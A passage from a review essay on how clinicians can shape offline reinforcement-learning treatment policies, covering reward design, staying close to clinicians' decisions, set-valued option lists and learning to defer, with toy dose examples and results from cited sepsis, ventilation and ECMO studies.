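| Final reward of ±100 instead of ±10 | Earlier readiness for several algorithms, but more anomalous actions and fewer patients meeting the criteria |
| No final reward | A wider variety of settings, most clearly for two algorithms |

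This supports a moderate version of the objection. Dropping the penalty for abrupt changes shortened one algorithm's average time to readiness in the sickest patients by about ten minutes, from 16.46 hours to 16.29. For some of the other changes, the default times quoted in the discussion differ from those in the main results, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their sizes. Multiplying the final reward by ten made the results considerably worse. That is a large change, but it is hard to see what reason a doctor could give for preferring 10 to 100. Clinical guidelines provide the criteria but not the sizes of the rewards. Chang and Kuo also leave clinicians' review of the system to future work, so these policies have been evaluated only in simulation.

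The language-model studies contain clearer examples. In a dose-adjustment task, Murphy and Saenz varied the strength of their bonus for informative questions. The agent asked 1.2 questions per patient at a strength of 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1, and 4.1 at 0.2, compared with 2.8 under the best strategy. Chen and colleagues kept the scores and their weights the same and changed only how the algorithm combined them. The agent asked 4.3 questions per patient in one version and 11.2 in the other. They ran each version once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

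Even a formula that clinicians helped to write can reward the wrong outcome. Yousuf and colleagues add the reward for ventilator-free days at every step, so a patient who stays on the ventilator longer collects it more times. Suppose that steps last an hour, the maximum is 28 ventilator-free days, the adjustable weight is 1, and all measurements are perfect. Without discounting, a patient who comes off after 7 days earns 0.75 at each of 168 steps, or 126 in total, while a patient who takes 14 days earns 0.5 at each of 336 steps, or 168. The slower recovery therefore scores higher. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the totals become about 61 and 48, and the faster recovery scores higher. In this example, whether the formula favors the outcome clinicians asked for depends on the discount factor, a technical setting that few of them would think to ask about.

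One defense of clinician-designed rewards is that every policy has a reward, so if clinicians don't choose the numbers, somebody else will. A reward based on death alone, for example, gives no weight to two months on dialysis, even though it looks neutral. This argument seems right, and it makes the policy's sensitivity to the reward a reason to involve clinicians more closely, but it doesn't show that they can supply the numbers.

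A second answer is to search for the numbers systematically. Yousuf, Li and colleagues did this in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, a version of their work published in March 2026. They chose the reward by multi-objective optimisation, which scores each goal separately and looks for settings at which no goal can improve without another getting worse. They report that this gave all the clinical goals fairer consideration. Usually many settings pass that test, though, so someone still has to choose between a little more time off the ventilator and slightly better oxygen levels. Unlike the choice between 10 and 100, this is a trade-off a doctor can have an opinion about.

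Learning from comparisons goes further, because the judge never sees a number. The method still has some settings to choose, such as the five grades and the relevance scores in the work of Tan and colleagues, but its results may not depend much on them. When the team dropped the relevance scores, the reward's correlation with days free of organ support fell from 0.48 to 0.44, still above the 0.38 for the reward based only on survival.

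The most practical answer is to have clinicians judge what the policy does, whatever formula produced it. A doctor with no view on whether a bonus should be 0.1 or 0.2 can still say that one question is too few for a patient with severe abdominal pain. Liévin and colleagues had clinicians do this with whole consultations, and Murphy and Saenz plan a blind review by a clinician. Judging doses of fluid and vasopressor is harder. A careless question is obvious to any doctor who reads the transcript, but whether a dose was right may not be clear until days later, and the doctors already disagreed about doses.

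## The view that the learner should stay close to what clinicians do

Doctors may struggle to judge a dose that a program suggests, but hospitals have records of the doses doctors chose for many thousands of patients. Many researchers think those choices should guide the program. They use patients' outcomes to choose among the treatments clinicians commonly give, and make it harder for the program to recommend anything else.

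Behaviour cloning is the extreme form of this idea: it trains a model to copy the treatments clinicians gave. For the toy patient, a cloned policy recommends the low dose because 60% of doctors give it. It would still recommend that dose if it were killing patients, because it ignores outcomes. Most researchers therefore look for methods that use clinicians' decisions without simply copying them.

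The best argument for staying close to what clinicians do is that doctors know things about the patient that are not in the record. In a hypothetical ward, one patient in ten looks grey and clammy, and nobody writes it down. With a high dose of vasopressor, 60% of these patients survive, compared with 50% on a low dose. Among the other patients, 80% survive on the high dose and 82% on the low one. A doctor who can see the patients gives each the right dose, and 79.8% survive overall. If everybody got the low dose, 78.8% would survive, and if everybody got the high dose, 78% would. No rule that uses only the record can match the doctor. In the record, the high dose also looks much worse than the low one, with 60% survival against 82%, because only clammy patients got it.

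This example supports trusting doctors more than it supports copying them. Because 90% of patients got the low dose, a cloned policy would give it to everybody. The policy would preserve what doctors usually do for patients with similar records, which may reflect years of experience, but it would lose what the doctor noticed about each patient.

A policy close to clinical practice is also easier to assess by importance sampling, because more patient records match it, and it is less affected by overestimates of the benefit of rarely used treatments.

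### Adding imitation to the objective

Supervised reinforcement learning rewards good outcomes and penalises departures from clinicians' recorded choices. A simple version for the toy patient scores each dose as 0.9 times its estimated value plus 0.1 times the share of clinicians who give it.

| Dose | Estimated value | Share of clinicians | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.660 |
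| Low | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.762 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.730 |

This small weight on practice changes the choice from the high dose to the low one, and any weight above about 0.04 would do the same. With the weight at 0.1, the program would still recommend the high dose if its estimated value were above 0.836. With the weight at 0.5, that value would have to be above 1.28, which is impossible because a chance of survival can't be higher than 1.

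The best-known medical version comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*. They used 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and tried to recommend each day's full list of medicines, chosen from the 1,000 most common. One neural network, the actor, proposes the list. Another, the critic, estimates the action value of what the actor proposes, with a reward of +15 if the patient survives and −15 if not. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one day to the next, summarises the patient's history for both. The actor's training maximises

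$$J(\theta)=(1-\epsilon)\,J_{RL}(\theta)-\epsilon\,J_{SL}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the actor's adjustable settings. $J_{RL}$ is the critic's estimate of how well patients will do, and $J_{SL}$ is a measure of error. It grows when the actor gives a low probability to a medicine the doctor prescribed, or a high probability to one the doctor did not. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and setting it to 1 gives behaviour cloning.

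The team measured how closely the program's choices matched the doctor's by dividing the number of medicines both chose by the number chosen by at least one of them. If each chooses ten medicines and six are the same, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

| Method | Estimated mortality | Overlap with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.1% | 0.376 |
| Deep Q-learning, outcomes only | 21.2% | 0.064 |
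| The same Q-learning with supervision added | 20.1% | 0.143 |
| Wang and colleagues' full method | 15.7% | 0.409 |

The outcomes-only program's prescriptions hardly ever matched the doctors'. Choosing from 1,000 medicines allows so many possible lists that the records cover almost none of them. Imitating doctors narrows the program's search to sensible lists. Surprisingly, the full method also matched doctors' prescriptions better than the model trained only to imitate them. The results were best on both measures with $\epsilon$ at 0.5 or 0.6. The formula adds two quantities on different scales, so these weights do not mean that outcomes and imitation mattered about equally.

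Wang and colleagues report that estimated mortality was 4.4 percentage points lower with their method than with the next-best algorithm (20.1%), not than with the doctors. Imitation probably accounts for only part of this difference. When they added supervision to deep Q-learning and changed nothing else, estimated mortality fell by 1.1 points. The full method also has a different architecture and a memory of earlier days.

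The mortality figures are weak evidence. The team grouped test cases by their estimated action values, calculated the share of patients who died in each group, and used the death rate corresponding to each policy's average value. If the critic overestimates the value of its policy, the estimated mortality will therefore look better. The team acknowledge that this measure differs from mortality in a real clinic, but say they used it because it was standard for tests on a computer.

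### Learning from clinicians in mild cases

A single weight pulls the program towards clinicians' decisions by the same amount for every patient, whether or not clinicians treat that kind of patient well. In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed switching between clinicians and the program according to how ill the patient is. They measured illness with the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and rises as more organs fail.

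Q-learning normally assumes the best available treatment at the next step. The switching rule drops that assumption when the score is below 5:

$$\text{target}=\begin{cases} r+\gamma\,Q^{\text{clin}}(s_{t+1},a^{\text{clin}}_{t+1}) & \text{if SOFA}<5\\[2pt] r+\gamma\,\widehat{\max_a}\,Q(s_{t+1},a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a^{\text{clin}}_{t+1}$ is the treatment the clinician actually gave next, and $Q^{\text{clin}}$ is the value of continuing as clinicians do. The hat marks an estimate of the best treatment's value, which is the average of one estimate that tends to be too high and one that tends to be too low. Suppose the best next treatment has an estimated value of 0.90 and the one the clinician gave has an estimated value of 0.86. The program learns from the 0.86 if the patient is mildly ill and from the 0.90 if the patient is sicker. This choice between values happens during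 training and does not involve a clinician taking over a patient's treatment.

In their review, Yazzourh and colleagues describe the rule the other way round, saying that the clinician's judgement is used only when the patient is critically ill. But they also say that a low SOFA score triggers it, and a low score means a milder illness. Wu and colleagues argue that clinicians are the better guide in mild cases. They cite earlier work by Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues, who found that mildly ill patients survived more often when their treatment was closer to what a program recommended, and that this pattern did not hold for severely ill patients. Wu and colleagues add that the best treatment for severe sepsis is still so uncertain that there is little expertise to draw on.

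That argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is an association, and doctors may have found it easier to give standard treatment to patients who were going to recover anyway. There is also a case for the opposite rule, because the sickest patients are fewer and more varied, which may make a program's estimates least reliable for them.

On the test records, the team estimated survival at 97.81% under the program with the switching rule, 97.49% under the same program without it, and 83.26% under the clinicians. The rule therefore accounts for 0.32 points of the 14.55-point gain over the clinicians. In a second database of 1,500 patients, the rule made a larger difference, with estimated survival at 95.83% with it and 94.62% without it.

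The survival estimates are hard to accept as they stand, because they imply that better doses of fluid and vasopressor alone would cut deaths from about 17 in 100 to 2 in 100. The estimates also depend heavily on choices unrelated to clinicians' expertise. Describing patients with 37 measurements instead of 45 raised one comparison program's estimated survival from 89.35% to 96.48%, a change more than 20 times as large as the effect of the switching rule. Wu and colleagues recognise that their program may misjudge treatments outside the range of the records, and planned to look at methods designed for offline data.

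The rule did affect the recommended doses. The program with clinicians' values recommended less vasopressor than a comparison program without them, but still more than the doctors gave.

### Departing only when the evidence is strong enough

Severity is an indirect guide to when a program's choice should override a doctor's. A more direct guide is how certain it is that the program's choice is better. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) builds this certainty into training. Its method works backwards from the last decision and follows these steps at each one.

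1. Draw many different models of how patients respond to treatment, favouring those that fit the records well. Where the records are plentiful the models agree, and where they are thin the models differ widely.
2. Calculate the action values in each model.
3. Let half of the models vote on the best treatment.
4. In the other half, count how often that treatment is no better than the one clinicians usually give.
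5. If the share is below a chosen level $\alpha$, recommend the new treatment. Otherwise, keep the usual one.

Suppose the high dose wins the vote for the toy patient, but is no better than the low dose in 35 of the 100 models in the other half. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the program recommends the low dose. If more records reduced that count from 35 to 3, it would recommend the high dose.

Unlike the weight $\epsilon$ in supervised reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ has a meaning that a doctor can understand and argue about. It is the largest chance she will accept that the new treatment is no improvement. She might want 1% for a dangerous drug and 10% for a harmless one.

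The method also adapts to how much doctors agree. When nearly all of them follow a good guideline, the alternatives are rare in the records and their values remain uncertain, so the program sticks with the guideline. When doctors disagree and try many treatments, the records contain more evidence about each option, and the program is freer to choose. Sonabend-W and colleagues object to a general pull towards practice because, they argue, it leads to worse treatment when the records are a noisy version of what experts would do.

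They illustrated the benefit with a standard test problem in which a swimmer can earn a small reward by going left or a large one by swimming upstream to the right. At one point in the river, the estimated value of going left was higher on average, but very uncertain. A program that used only the averages would have gone left. With the statistical test, the program kept to the demonstrator's choice of swimming right, which was correct.

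The result for sepsis was less encouraging. The team used 12,991 patient records from MIMIC-III, each with ten four-hour steps, and sorted patients' conditions into 1,000 groups with 25 possible treatments. Their program hardly departed from what the doctors did, and they concluded that it could not do better with the available data. Policies from several other methods departed more and had much lower estimated values. This is unsurprising, because the training records contain about 104,000 decisions for 25,000 combinations of condition and treatment, or about four each, and most of those decisions involve the common treatments.

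The test only protects against having too few records. More records from the ward with the clammy patients would have the same confounding, so they would increase the program's confidence that the high dose was harmful.

### Limiting how far a setting can move

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, took a simpler approach and barred large changes outright. They used records of 1,118 intensive care admissions of patients with COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Every hour, their policy chose the ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. They divided each setting into a few bands and let the policy move it by only one band at a time. They call this the "king-knight" rule, after chess, where the king moves one square in any direction. The rule also limits when the policy can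 recommend taking the patient off the ventilator.

The reasoning is that an unstable patient may not tolerate a sudden change, even to a setting that would be right in the long run. The rule doesn't require estimating what doctors would do, and a nurse could check it at a glance.

However, a policy can stay close to the current setting and still be far from what a doctor would do. If a patient on 50% oxygen suddenly deteriorates, a doctor might go straight to 100%. Under the rule, the policy would have to stop at the next band and wait an hour. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' decisions can be better than the restricted policy's because the rule bars some choices that are riskier but possibly best.

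They also found that restricting actions does not remove the need to look at the policy itself. One model scored well in all their numerical tests but was biased against combining high pressure with high oxygen, and they thought this bias could rule it out for clinical use.

### What later methods kept

Two papers from November 2026 develop these ideas. Both still aim to improve on clinicians without going far from them, and in both, how far the program may depart from clinicians' decisions depends on the patient's condition. Neither uses a severity score to decide when to follow doctors, which was Wu's team's method, and neither adds Wang's penalty to the training objective.

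*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a count instead of the statistical test. The study covers 78 children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Every hour, the program recommends raising, lowering or maintaining each of four settings. It sorts the children's conditions into 100 groups and counts how often clinicians took each action in each group. If the count reaches a threshold, the program can choose that action based on its estimated value. Otherwise, the action keeps the probability that clinicians gave it. The method builds on 2019 work by Romain Laroche and colleagues.

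Suppose the toy patient's group contains 100 records, 10 of them with the high dose. With a threshold of 10, all three doses have enough records, and the program always recommends the high dose. With a threshold of 15, the high dose has too few records, so the program recommends it 10% of the time, as often as clinicians chose it. The other 90% goes to the low dose, the better of the two remaining options. The average value is then 0.782, compared with 0.758 under current practice.

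The results show the trade-off between imitation and improvement. A higher estimated value is better, and disagreement is the share of decisions where the policy's preferred action differs from the clinicians'.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | −0.18 | 68% |
| Constrained, threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Constrained, threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Constrained, threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
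| Imitation only | −4.32 | 6% |

With the lowest threshold, the constrained policy gets about 31% of the estimated gain from abandoning imitation altogether. We can't tell from these records how much of the other 69% is real, because the outcomes-only policy disagrees with clinicians two times in three, so its estimated value depends heavily on guesses about treatments the children seldom received. The imitation policy's low rate of disagreement is also less impressive than it looks, because clinicians usually left each setting alone, and a model can often match them by recommending no change.

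Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, wait until after training to balance imitation of clinicians against expected outcomes. They train a language model to imitate clinicians' doses of fluid and vasopressor. For each decision, they draw eight suggestions from it and use a separate model, trained on outcomes, to choose one. This second model excludes suggestions whose estimated values are too uncertain, unless all of them are, and selects the remaining suggestion with the highest estimated value.

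The number of suggestions controls how far the policy can move from clinicians' practice. With only one, the policy imitates them. If the suggestions for the toy patient follow the clinicians' frequencies and there is no check for uncertainty, the program recommends the high dose whenever it appears among the suggestions. The chance of that is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, with four suggestions and $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, with eight. So a policy that chooses only among clinicians' own treatments can still give most patients a dose that one doctor in ten would choose.

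On 500 test patients, the estimated value was 0.881 for this policy and 0.667 for the clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. The difference was 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). In 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, with a simpler choice of five vasopressor levels, the difference was 0.058 (95% interval −0.043 to 0.172), so there may have been no improvement there.

This study also tests the claim that a policy close to clinicians' practice is easier to evaluate. It uses importance sampling, but caps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the clinicians' at any step where the two differ by more than a factor of 20. When the program chose the treatment with the highest value out of all 25, the cap applied to 91.8% of decisions. When it chose among eight suggestions, the cap applied to 47–48%. This is a real improvement, but the evaluation is still shaky because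 nearly half of its ratios had to be altered.

Even pure imitation was hard to evaluate. The main method gave the imitating language model a value of −0.108, with an interval from −0.367 to 1.411, although the highest possible value is 1. The estimate is this imprecise because small differences between the model and the doctors multiply across steps. If the model is 1.2 times as likely as the doctors to choose the recorded dose at each of 18 steps, that patient's weight is about 27, compared with about 0.02 if it is 0.8 times as likely. Pei and colleagues accept that their evaluation is imprecise for every policy that departs from their model of the clinicians, including the imitation policy.

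Researchers also still set strict limits on the available treatments. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* restricts a program for herbal prescriptions to the levels of treatment that clinicians had used. Researchers still count agreement with doctors as a mark of success, and *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports it alongside measures of policy quality and safety.

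### Copying mistakes along with expertise

The obvious objection to this view is that clinicians make mistakes, and a policy that stays close to them will make the same ones. The MIMIC-III records end in 2012, so a policy that stays close to them will follow the practice of that time. Yazzourh and colleagues consider supervised reinforcement learning an excellent way to emulate practitioners, but say that it cannot propose alternative or less explored treatments.

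That complaint is overstated. In the toy example, the penalty rules out a rare treatment that seems slightly better but allows one that seems much better. Even with supervision, Wang's program left out or added many medicines compared with a typical list. The complaint does accurately describe the method's tendency, and it becomes literally true when the weight on imitation is high enough.

A program that copies what most doctors do also avoids some individual doctors' mistakes. For the toy patient, always giving the low dose corrects the mistake of the 30% of doctors who give her nothing, and so achieves slightly more than half of the possible gain. Staying close to practice can therefore still improve on the average doctor, especially where practice varies for no good reason.

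A learner that stays close to what clinicians do will not correct mistakes that most of them share. Suppose the high dose is better, but doctors have rarely given it. The penalty counts against it, the statistical test finds too little evidence for it, and the number of times it was given falls below the threshold. If doctors then follow the program's advice, the next set of records will contain even fewer high doses, and so even less evidence about whether they work better.

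Defenders of these methods can reply that the problem is the records, which contain too little data on the high dose. An unconstrained program might recommend that dose, but its recommendation would be a guess, and for every neglected treatment that is better than usual care, there may be several that doctors neglect because they are worse. This seems a good reason not to act on the guess with real patients. It also means that these methods can't discover a treatment that doctors have hardly tried, which would require a trial.

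Limits on the learner should loosen as evidence accumulates. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses a general version of the problem, in which people set an upper and a lower limit on an algorithm's decisions. When data are scarce, sensible limits prevent large errors. As the data grow and the algorithm's own errors shrink, limits keep helping only if the best decision almost always lies between them or if they keep getting more accurate. A fixed rule like one band per hour might therefore help a program trained on a thousand patients but hinder one trained on a million. The count and the statistical test loosen automatically as records accumulate, which is a good reason to prefer them. But more records do not remove confounding. *Medical world models* (2026) notes that clinical records reflect physicians' behaviour and institutional practices, and calls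 for limits based on uncertainty and clinical plausibility, along with tests on future patients.

None of these replies recovers the information the doctor on the other ward got from looking at a clammy patient. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) proposes using such information by letting doctors make the early decisions and switching to the learned policy later. Early in treatment, doctors act on many things that nobody has recorded yet. As the patient's response, side effects and test results are added, the record contains more of what the doctor knows. The paper argues that switching at the right moment can do better than following either the doctors or the learned policy throughout.

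This approach suits a chronic illness, where the second or third choice of drug may matter as much as the first. It suits sepsis less well, because many of the important decisions come in the first few hours. Someone also has to judge when the record contains as much relevant information as the doctor has, and they can't tell this from the record alone.

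## The view that the policy should offer options and the clinician should choose

A doctor who examines the patient may learn something that should change the dose, so on this view the program should leave her a choice. It should work out which treatments are about equally good for patients with similar records and offer them all. The doctor then chooses using what the record leaves out, such as a shortage of one drug, a side effect the patient has had before, or the patient's wishes.

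Offering a list of options is useful only if several treatments often have nearly the same value. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, expect this when survival is the reward, because two doses can lead to the same survival rate while one causes much worse side effects. With a list, nobody has to decide in advance how heavily the reward should penalize side effects.

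A list of options can also improve on current practice when doctors learn nothing at the bedside. Suppose the program offers the toy patient the low and high doses, and doctors choose between them in the same six-to-one ratio as before. Her chance of survival rises from 0.758 to 0.783 because the list excludes giving her nothing.

### Which treatments go on the list

A *set-valued policy* gives a set of treatments for each state instead of a single one. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, introduced the idea because they thought doctors were unlikely to accept a policy that left little room for their input. In the simplest version, a treatment goes on the list if its value is within a set fraction of the best:

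$$\pi(s)=\{a : Q^*(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best treatment in state $s$, and $\zeta$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the toy patient's threshold is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, so the list includes the low dose (0.78) and the high dose (0.80) but excludes giving no dose (0.70).

Tang and colleagues prefer a fraction to a fixed margin because the same margin matters more to a sicker patient. A loss of 0.04 is a twentieth of a 0.80 chance of survival but a fifth of a 0.20 chance. However, which doses fall within a given fraction of the best one depends on where the scale starts. If death scores −1 instead of 0, the three doses are worth 0.40, 0.56 and 0.60. The threshold becomes 0.57 and the low dose drops off the list, although the patient's chance of survival with each dose is the same as before.

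### Allowing for later choices

The simple rule also assumes that the doctor will make the best choice at every later step, when in fact the policy will offer her a list then too. If each of 18 decisions gives up 5% of the remaining value, a 0.80 chance of survival falls to about 0.32. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore judge a set-valued policy by its worst case, in which the doctor always picks the weakest treatment on the list:

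$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

They require this worst-case value to be at least $(1-\zeta)V^*(s)$ in every state, so the tolerance covers the whole course of treatment.

This changes the toy patient's list. In four hours, her chance of survival with the best treatment will be 0.90 if she has improved and 0.50 if she has worsened. Suppose the later lists also include a treatment worth 0.86 if she has improved and one worth 0.48 if she has worsened, each within 5% of the best. In the worst case, the high dose now is worth 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.48, or 0.765, and stays on the list. The low dose is worth 0.746 and is removed. Removing the 0.86 treatment from the later list would raise the low dose's worst case to 0.774 and return it to the current list, so offering more options at one step can mean offering fewer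 at another.

Milani Fard and Pineau looked for the policy with the most options in total. Their search time grows exponentially with the number of states and treatments, but was manageable for data from STAR*D, the depression trial. They described patients by symptom severity and treatment step, considered 19 possible treatments, and assigned a reward of 1 for remission. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step, the best choice was cognitive therapy. A tolerance of 1.5% added the drug sertraline, and 2% added two more drug treatments. They suggest giving doctors the lists for several tolerances, so that a doctor who trusts her own assessment more can use a longer list.

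### Learning the lists from records

The search needs a model of how patients respond to treatment. Tang and colleagues replaced the search with a form of Q-learning that works directly from recorded steps.

1. Run ordinary Q-learning to estimate $V^*$, the best achievable value in each state.
2. Take a recorded step, in which a patient in state $s$ received treatment $a$ and moved to state $s'$.
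3. List the treatments in $s'$ whose current estimated values reach $(1-\zeta)V^*(s')$.
4. Move the estimate for $a$ in $s$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the *worst* treatment on that list. If the list is empty, use the best treatment available.
5. Repeat over many records, then apply the same threshold to produce the final lists.

Tang and colleagues proved that this method converges to a unique answer if patients can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. When patients can return, there may be no stable answer, because adding a treatment to the list may create a loop that makes the treatment's worst-case value too low for it to stay on the list, while removing it breaks the loop and makes it eligible again.

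The method worked well on simple simulated tasks. In a chain of states with four actions each, a 5% tolerance gave an average of 2.75 actions per state, and the worst choices among them still earned 95.2% of the best value. In a task where a character must cross a frozen lake without falling in, the method found several routes and stayed within its tolerance. At tolerances below 4%, the simple rule gave slightly longer lists but exceeded its own limit.

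For sepsis, the team used 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III and a set-up close to the AI Clinician's, again with rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death. They changed the fluid doses to more clinically relevant volumes on a critical care physician's advice. With a 5% tolerance, half the states had more than one treatment on the list.

| Policy | Estimated value, first method | Estimated value, second method |
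|---|---|---|
| Best single treatment | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Lists with 5% tolerance | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The clinicians' patients averaged 73.1. Both methods combine importance sampling with predictions from a model, and the second also uses weighted importance sampling. The lists lowered the estimated value by 8% under the first method and by just under 3% under the second. The 8% loss exceeds the 5% tolerance, even though the evaluation did not assume that doctors always chose the worst option. This does not contradict the proof, because sepsis patients can return to earlier states and death has a negative reward. Tang and colleagues suggest adding time to the state, so that patients could not return to an earlier one.

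Patients in better condition had more options on average than sicker ones. The team's explanation is that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. If that is right, doctors have more options to choose from when their choice has less effect on the patient.

### Handing over the whole decision

Learning to defer is a simpler way to share decisions. At each step, the system either uses the program's treatment or leaves the decision to the clinician. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applies this to antibiotic prescriptions. The program takes over only when the clinician seems likely to choose an ineffective drug, partly because clinicians who get too many computer alerts tire of them.

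The antibiotic study treats each prescription as a separate decision. When treatment has several stages, the timing of the handover matters because the program's choice now affects the patient's condition when the doctor takes over. Suppose the program would give the toy patient nothing, while the doctor would give the low dose. If the system waits four hours before calling the doctor, the patient has a 50% chance of getting worse in that time, compared with 30% if the doctor decides now.

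Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, built this into their method. They compare letting the clinician decide now with waiting one more step, allowing for later handovers in both cases. The system defers if

$$P\big(V_{\text{program now}}<V_{\text{clinician now}}-c\big)>\tau$$

where $c$ is the cost of the clinician's time and $\tau$ is a safety threshold. They estimate the probability by counting across many sampled models, as Sonabend-W and colleagues did. For the toy patient, the two values are 0.70 and 0.78, so a cost of 0.02 still favours the doctor. If the inequality holds in 80 of 100 models and $\tau$ is 0.5, the system calls her now. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller $c$ in critical care than in chronic illness, which makes the system call the doctor more readily.

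They tested the method on an artificial task in which the program makes mistakes that lead to a bad state a few steps later. A version that considered only the immediate reward didn't defer to the expert until the patient was already in the bad state. The full method deferred earlier. It handed over 51% of decisions and scored 8.0 on average, compared with 5.5 for the expert alone and −1.8 for the program alone. In a diabetes simulator, it deferred 40% of the time and scored 36.9, compared with 34.2 for the simulated clinician and 13.2 for the program.

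That clinician was another program trained by Q-learning. A further test on HIV records replaced the expert with treatments from guidelines and clinical collaborators. The experiments show that a system can learn when to switch to a better policy, but a real doctor would also need time to understand a case that a program had been managing.

### Whether the options are really equal

Two treatments can have similar estimated values without being equally good. The toy patient's high dose has an estimated value of 0.80, based on a tenth of the records, so its true value could be well below the low dose's. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) calls evaluating sequential decisions from past records "a fundamentally hard problem", and a small difference between values is especially hard to establish.

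In some states, Tang's lists treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang's team suggests that these patients may have been so ill that outcomes were similar either way. But the estimated values may also be wrong, since doctors usually give the highest doses only to the sickest patients. A doctor who saw these two options side by side would have good reason to doubt the list.

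*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) bases the list on the uncertainty instead. One of its methods calculates a range for each treatment's value, finds the highest lower limit, and keeps every treatment whose upper limit reaches that level. Suppose the toy patient's ranges are 0.67–0.73 for no dose, 0.76–0.80 for the low dose and 0.70–0.90 for the high dose. The highest lower limit is 0.76, so the list contains the low and high doses.

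The 5% tolerance gave this same list, but for a different reason. The tolerance includes both doses because they seem about equally good, while the ranges include both because the records cannot show which is better. In the first case, a doctor can reasonably choose by side effects or cost. In the second, one dose may be much worse, so she should probably be more careful about the one with few records. A list should therefore include the reason each treatment is on it.

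Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied their methods to single decisions about hormone doses in fertility treatment and about blood transfusion after injury. In the transfusion data, their preferred method left the decision open for 15% of new patients, and its estimated results were close to the clinicians'.

Confounding creates a more serious problem, because it can remove the option the doctor needs. In the records of the hypothetical ward with the clammy patients, survival is 60% on the high dose and 82% on the low one. A 5% tolerance sets the threshold at about 78%, so the list contains only the low dose. If the doctor had to choose from it, clammy patients' survival would fall from 60% to 50%. She can use what she knows about side effects, supplies and the patient's wishes to choose from a list, but the list may omit the treatment she knows gives the patient the best chance of survival.

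The clinician can still prescribe a treatment that is not on the list, but the guarantee does not cover it, because the worst-case value is calculated on the assumption that every choice comes from the list.

### What people do with a list

The experiments with people are encouraging, but the participants were not treating patients. Milani Fard and Pineau recruited people online to search for a target word by clicking through Wikipedia pages, with or without hints from a program that highlighted words from a set-valued policy. For three of four words, people with hints did significantly better than people without them, and also did better than the program alone. When the word was "marriage", people with hints found it 2.63 times on average, compared with 1.94 for people without hints and 1.88 for the program. The hints made no significant difference for the fourth word, on which the program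 was weak.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 1,600 people playing a wildfire game. Players who had to choose from a program's list did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the program on its own. This restriction probably helped people who were much worse than the program when playing alone, but the same rule would have harmed the clammy patients.

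Longer lists may also slow doctors down or discourage them from deciding. Redelmeier and Shafir surveyed family doctors using invented cases in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (1995). They found that 53% would start a new drug when choosing between two, compared with 72% when considering only one. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, repeated the scenario with 190 physicians and found no such difference. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 402 primary care physicians, found the opposite effect from the 1995 survey. When an alert suggested two or more alternatives to the current plan, 62% chose one, compared with 44% when it suggested only one.

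These studies measured what doctors chose, not how long they took. In the Wikipedia game, people given a highlighted list were faster for three of the four words than people given no help. In intensive care, though, the alternative to a list would be a single recommendation, and a doctor might have to choose every four hours for each patient.

A search found no studies in which clinicians used set-valued policies. But in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, some intensive care clinicians given single recommendations followed parts of them and adjusted the rest, so they may well want the freedom of a list of options.

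## The view that clinicians must be able to read and correct the policy

A doctor who adjusts a recommendation corrects only one dose for one patient. If the fault is in the policy, the next doctor has to notice it again. Many researchers therefore want clinicians to read the whole policy before anyone uses it, as they would read a new ward protocol, and to change the parts that make no sense.

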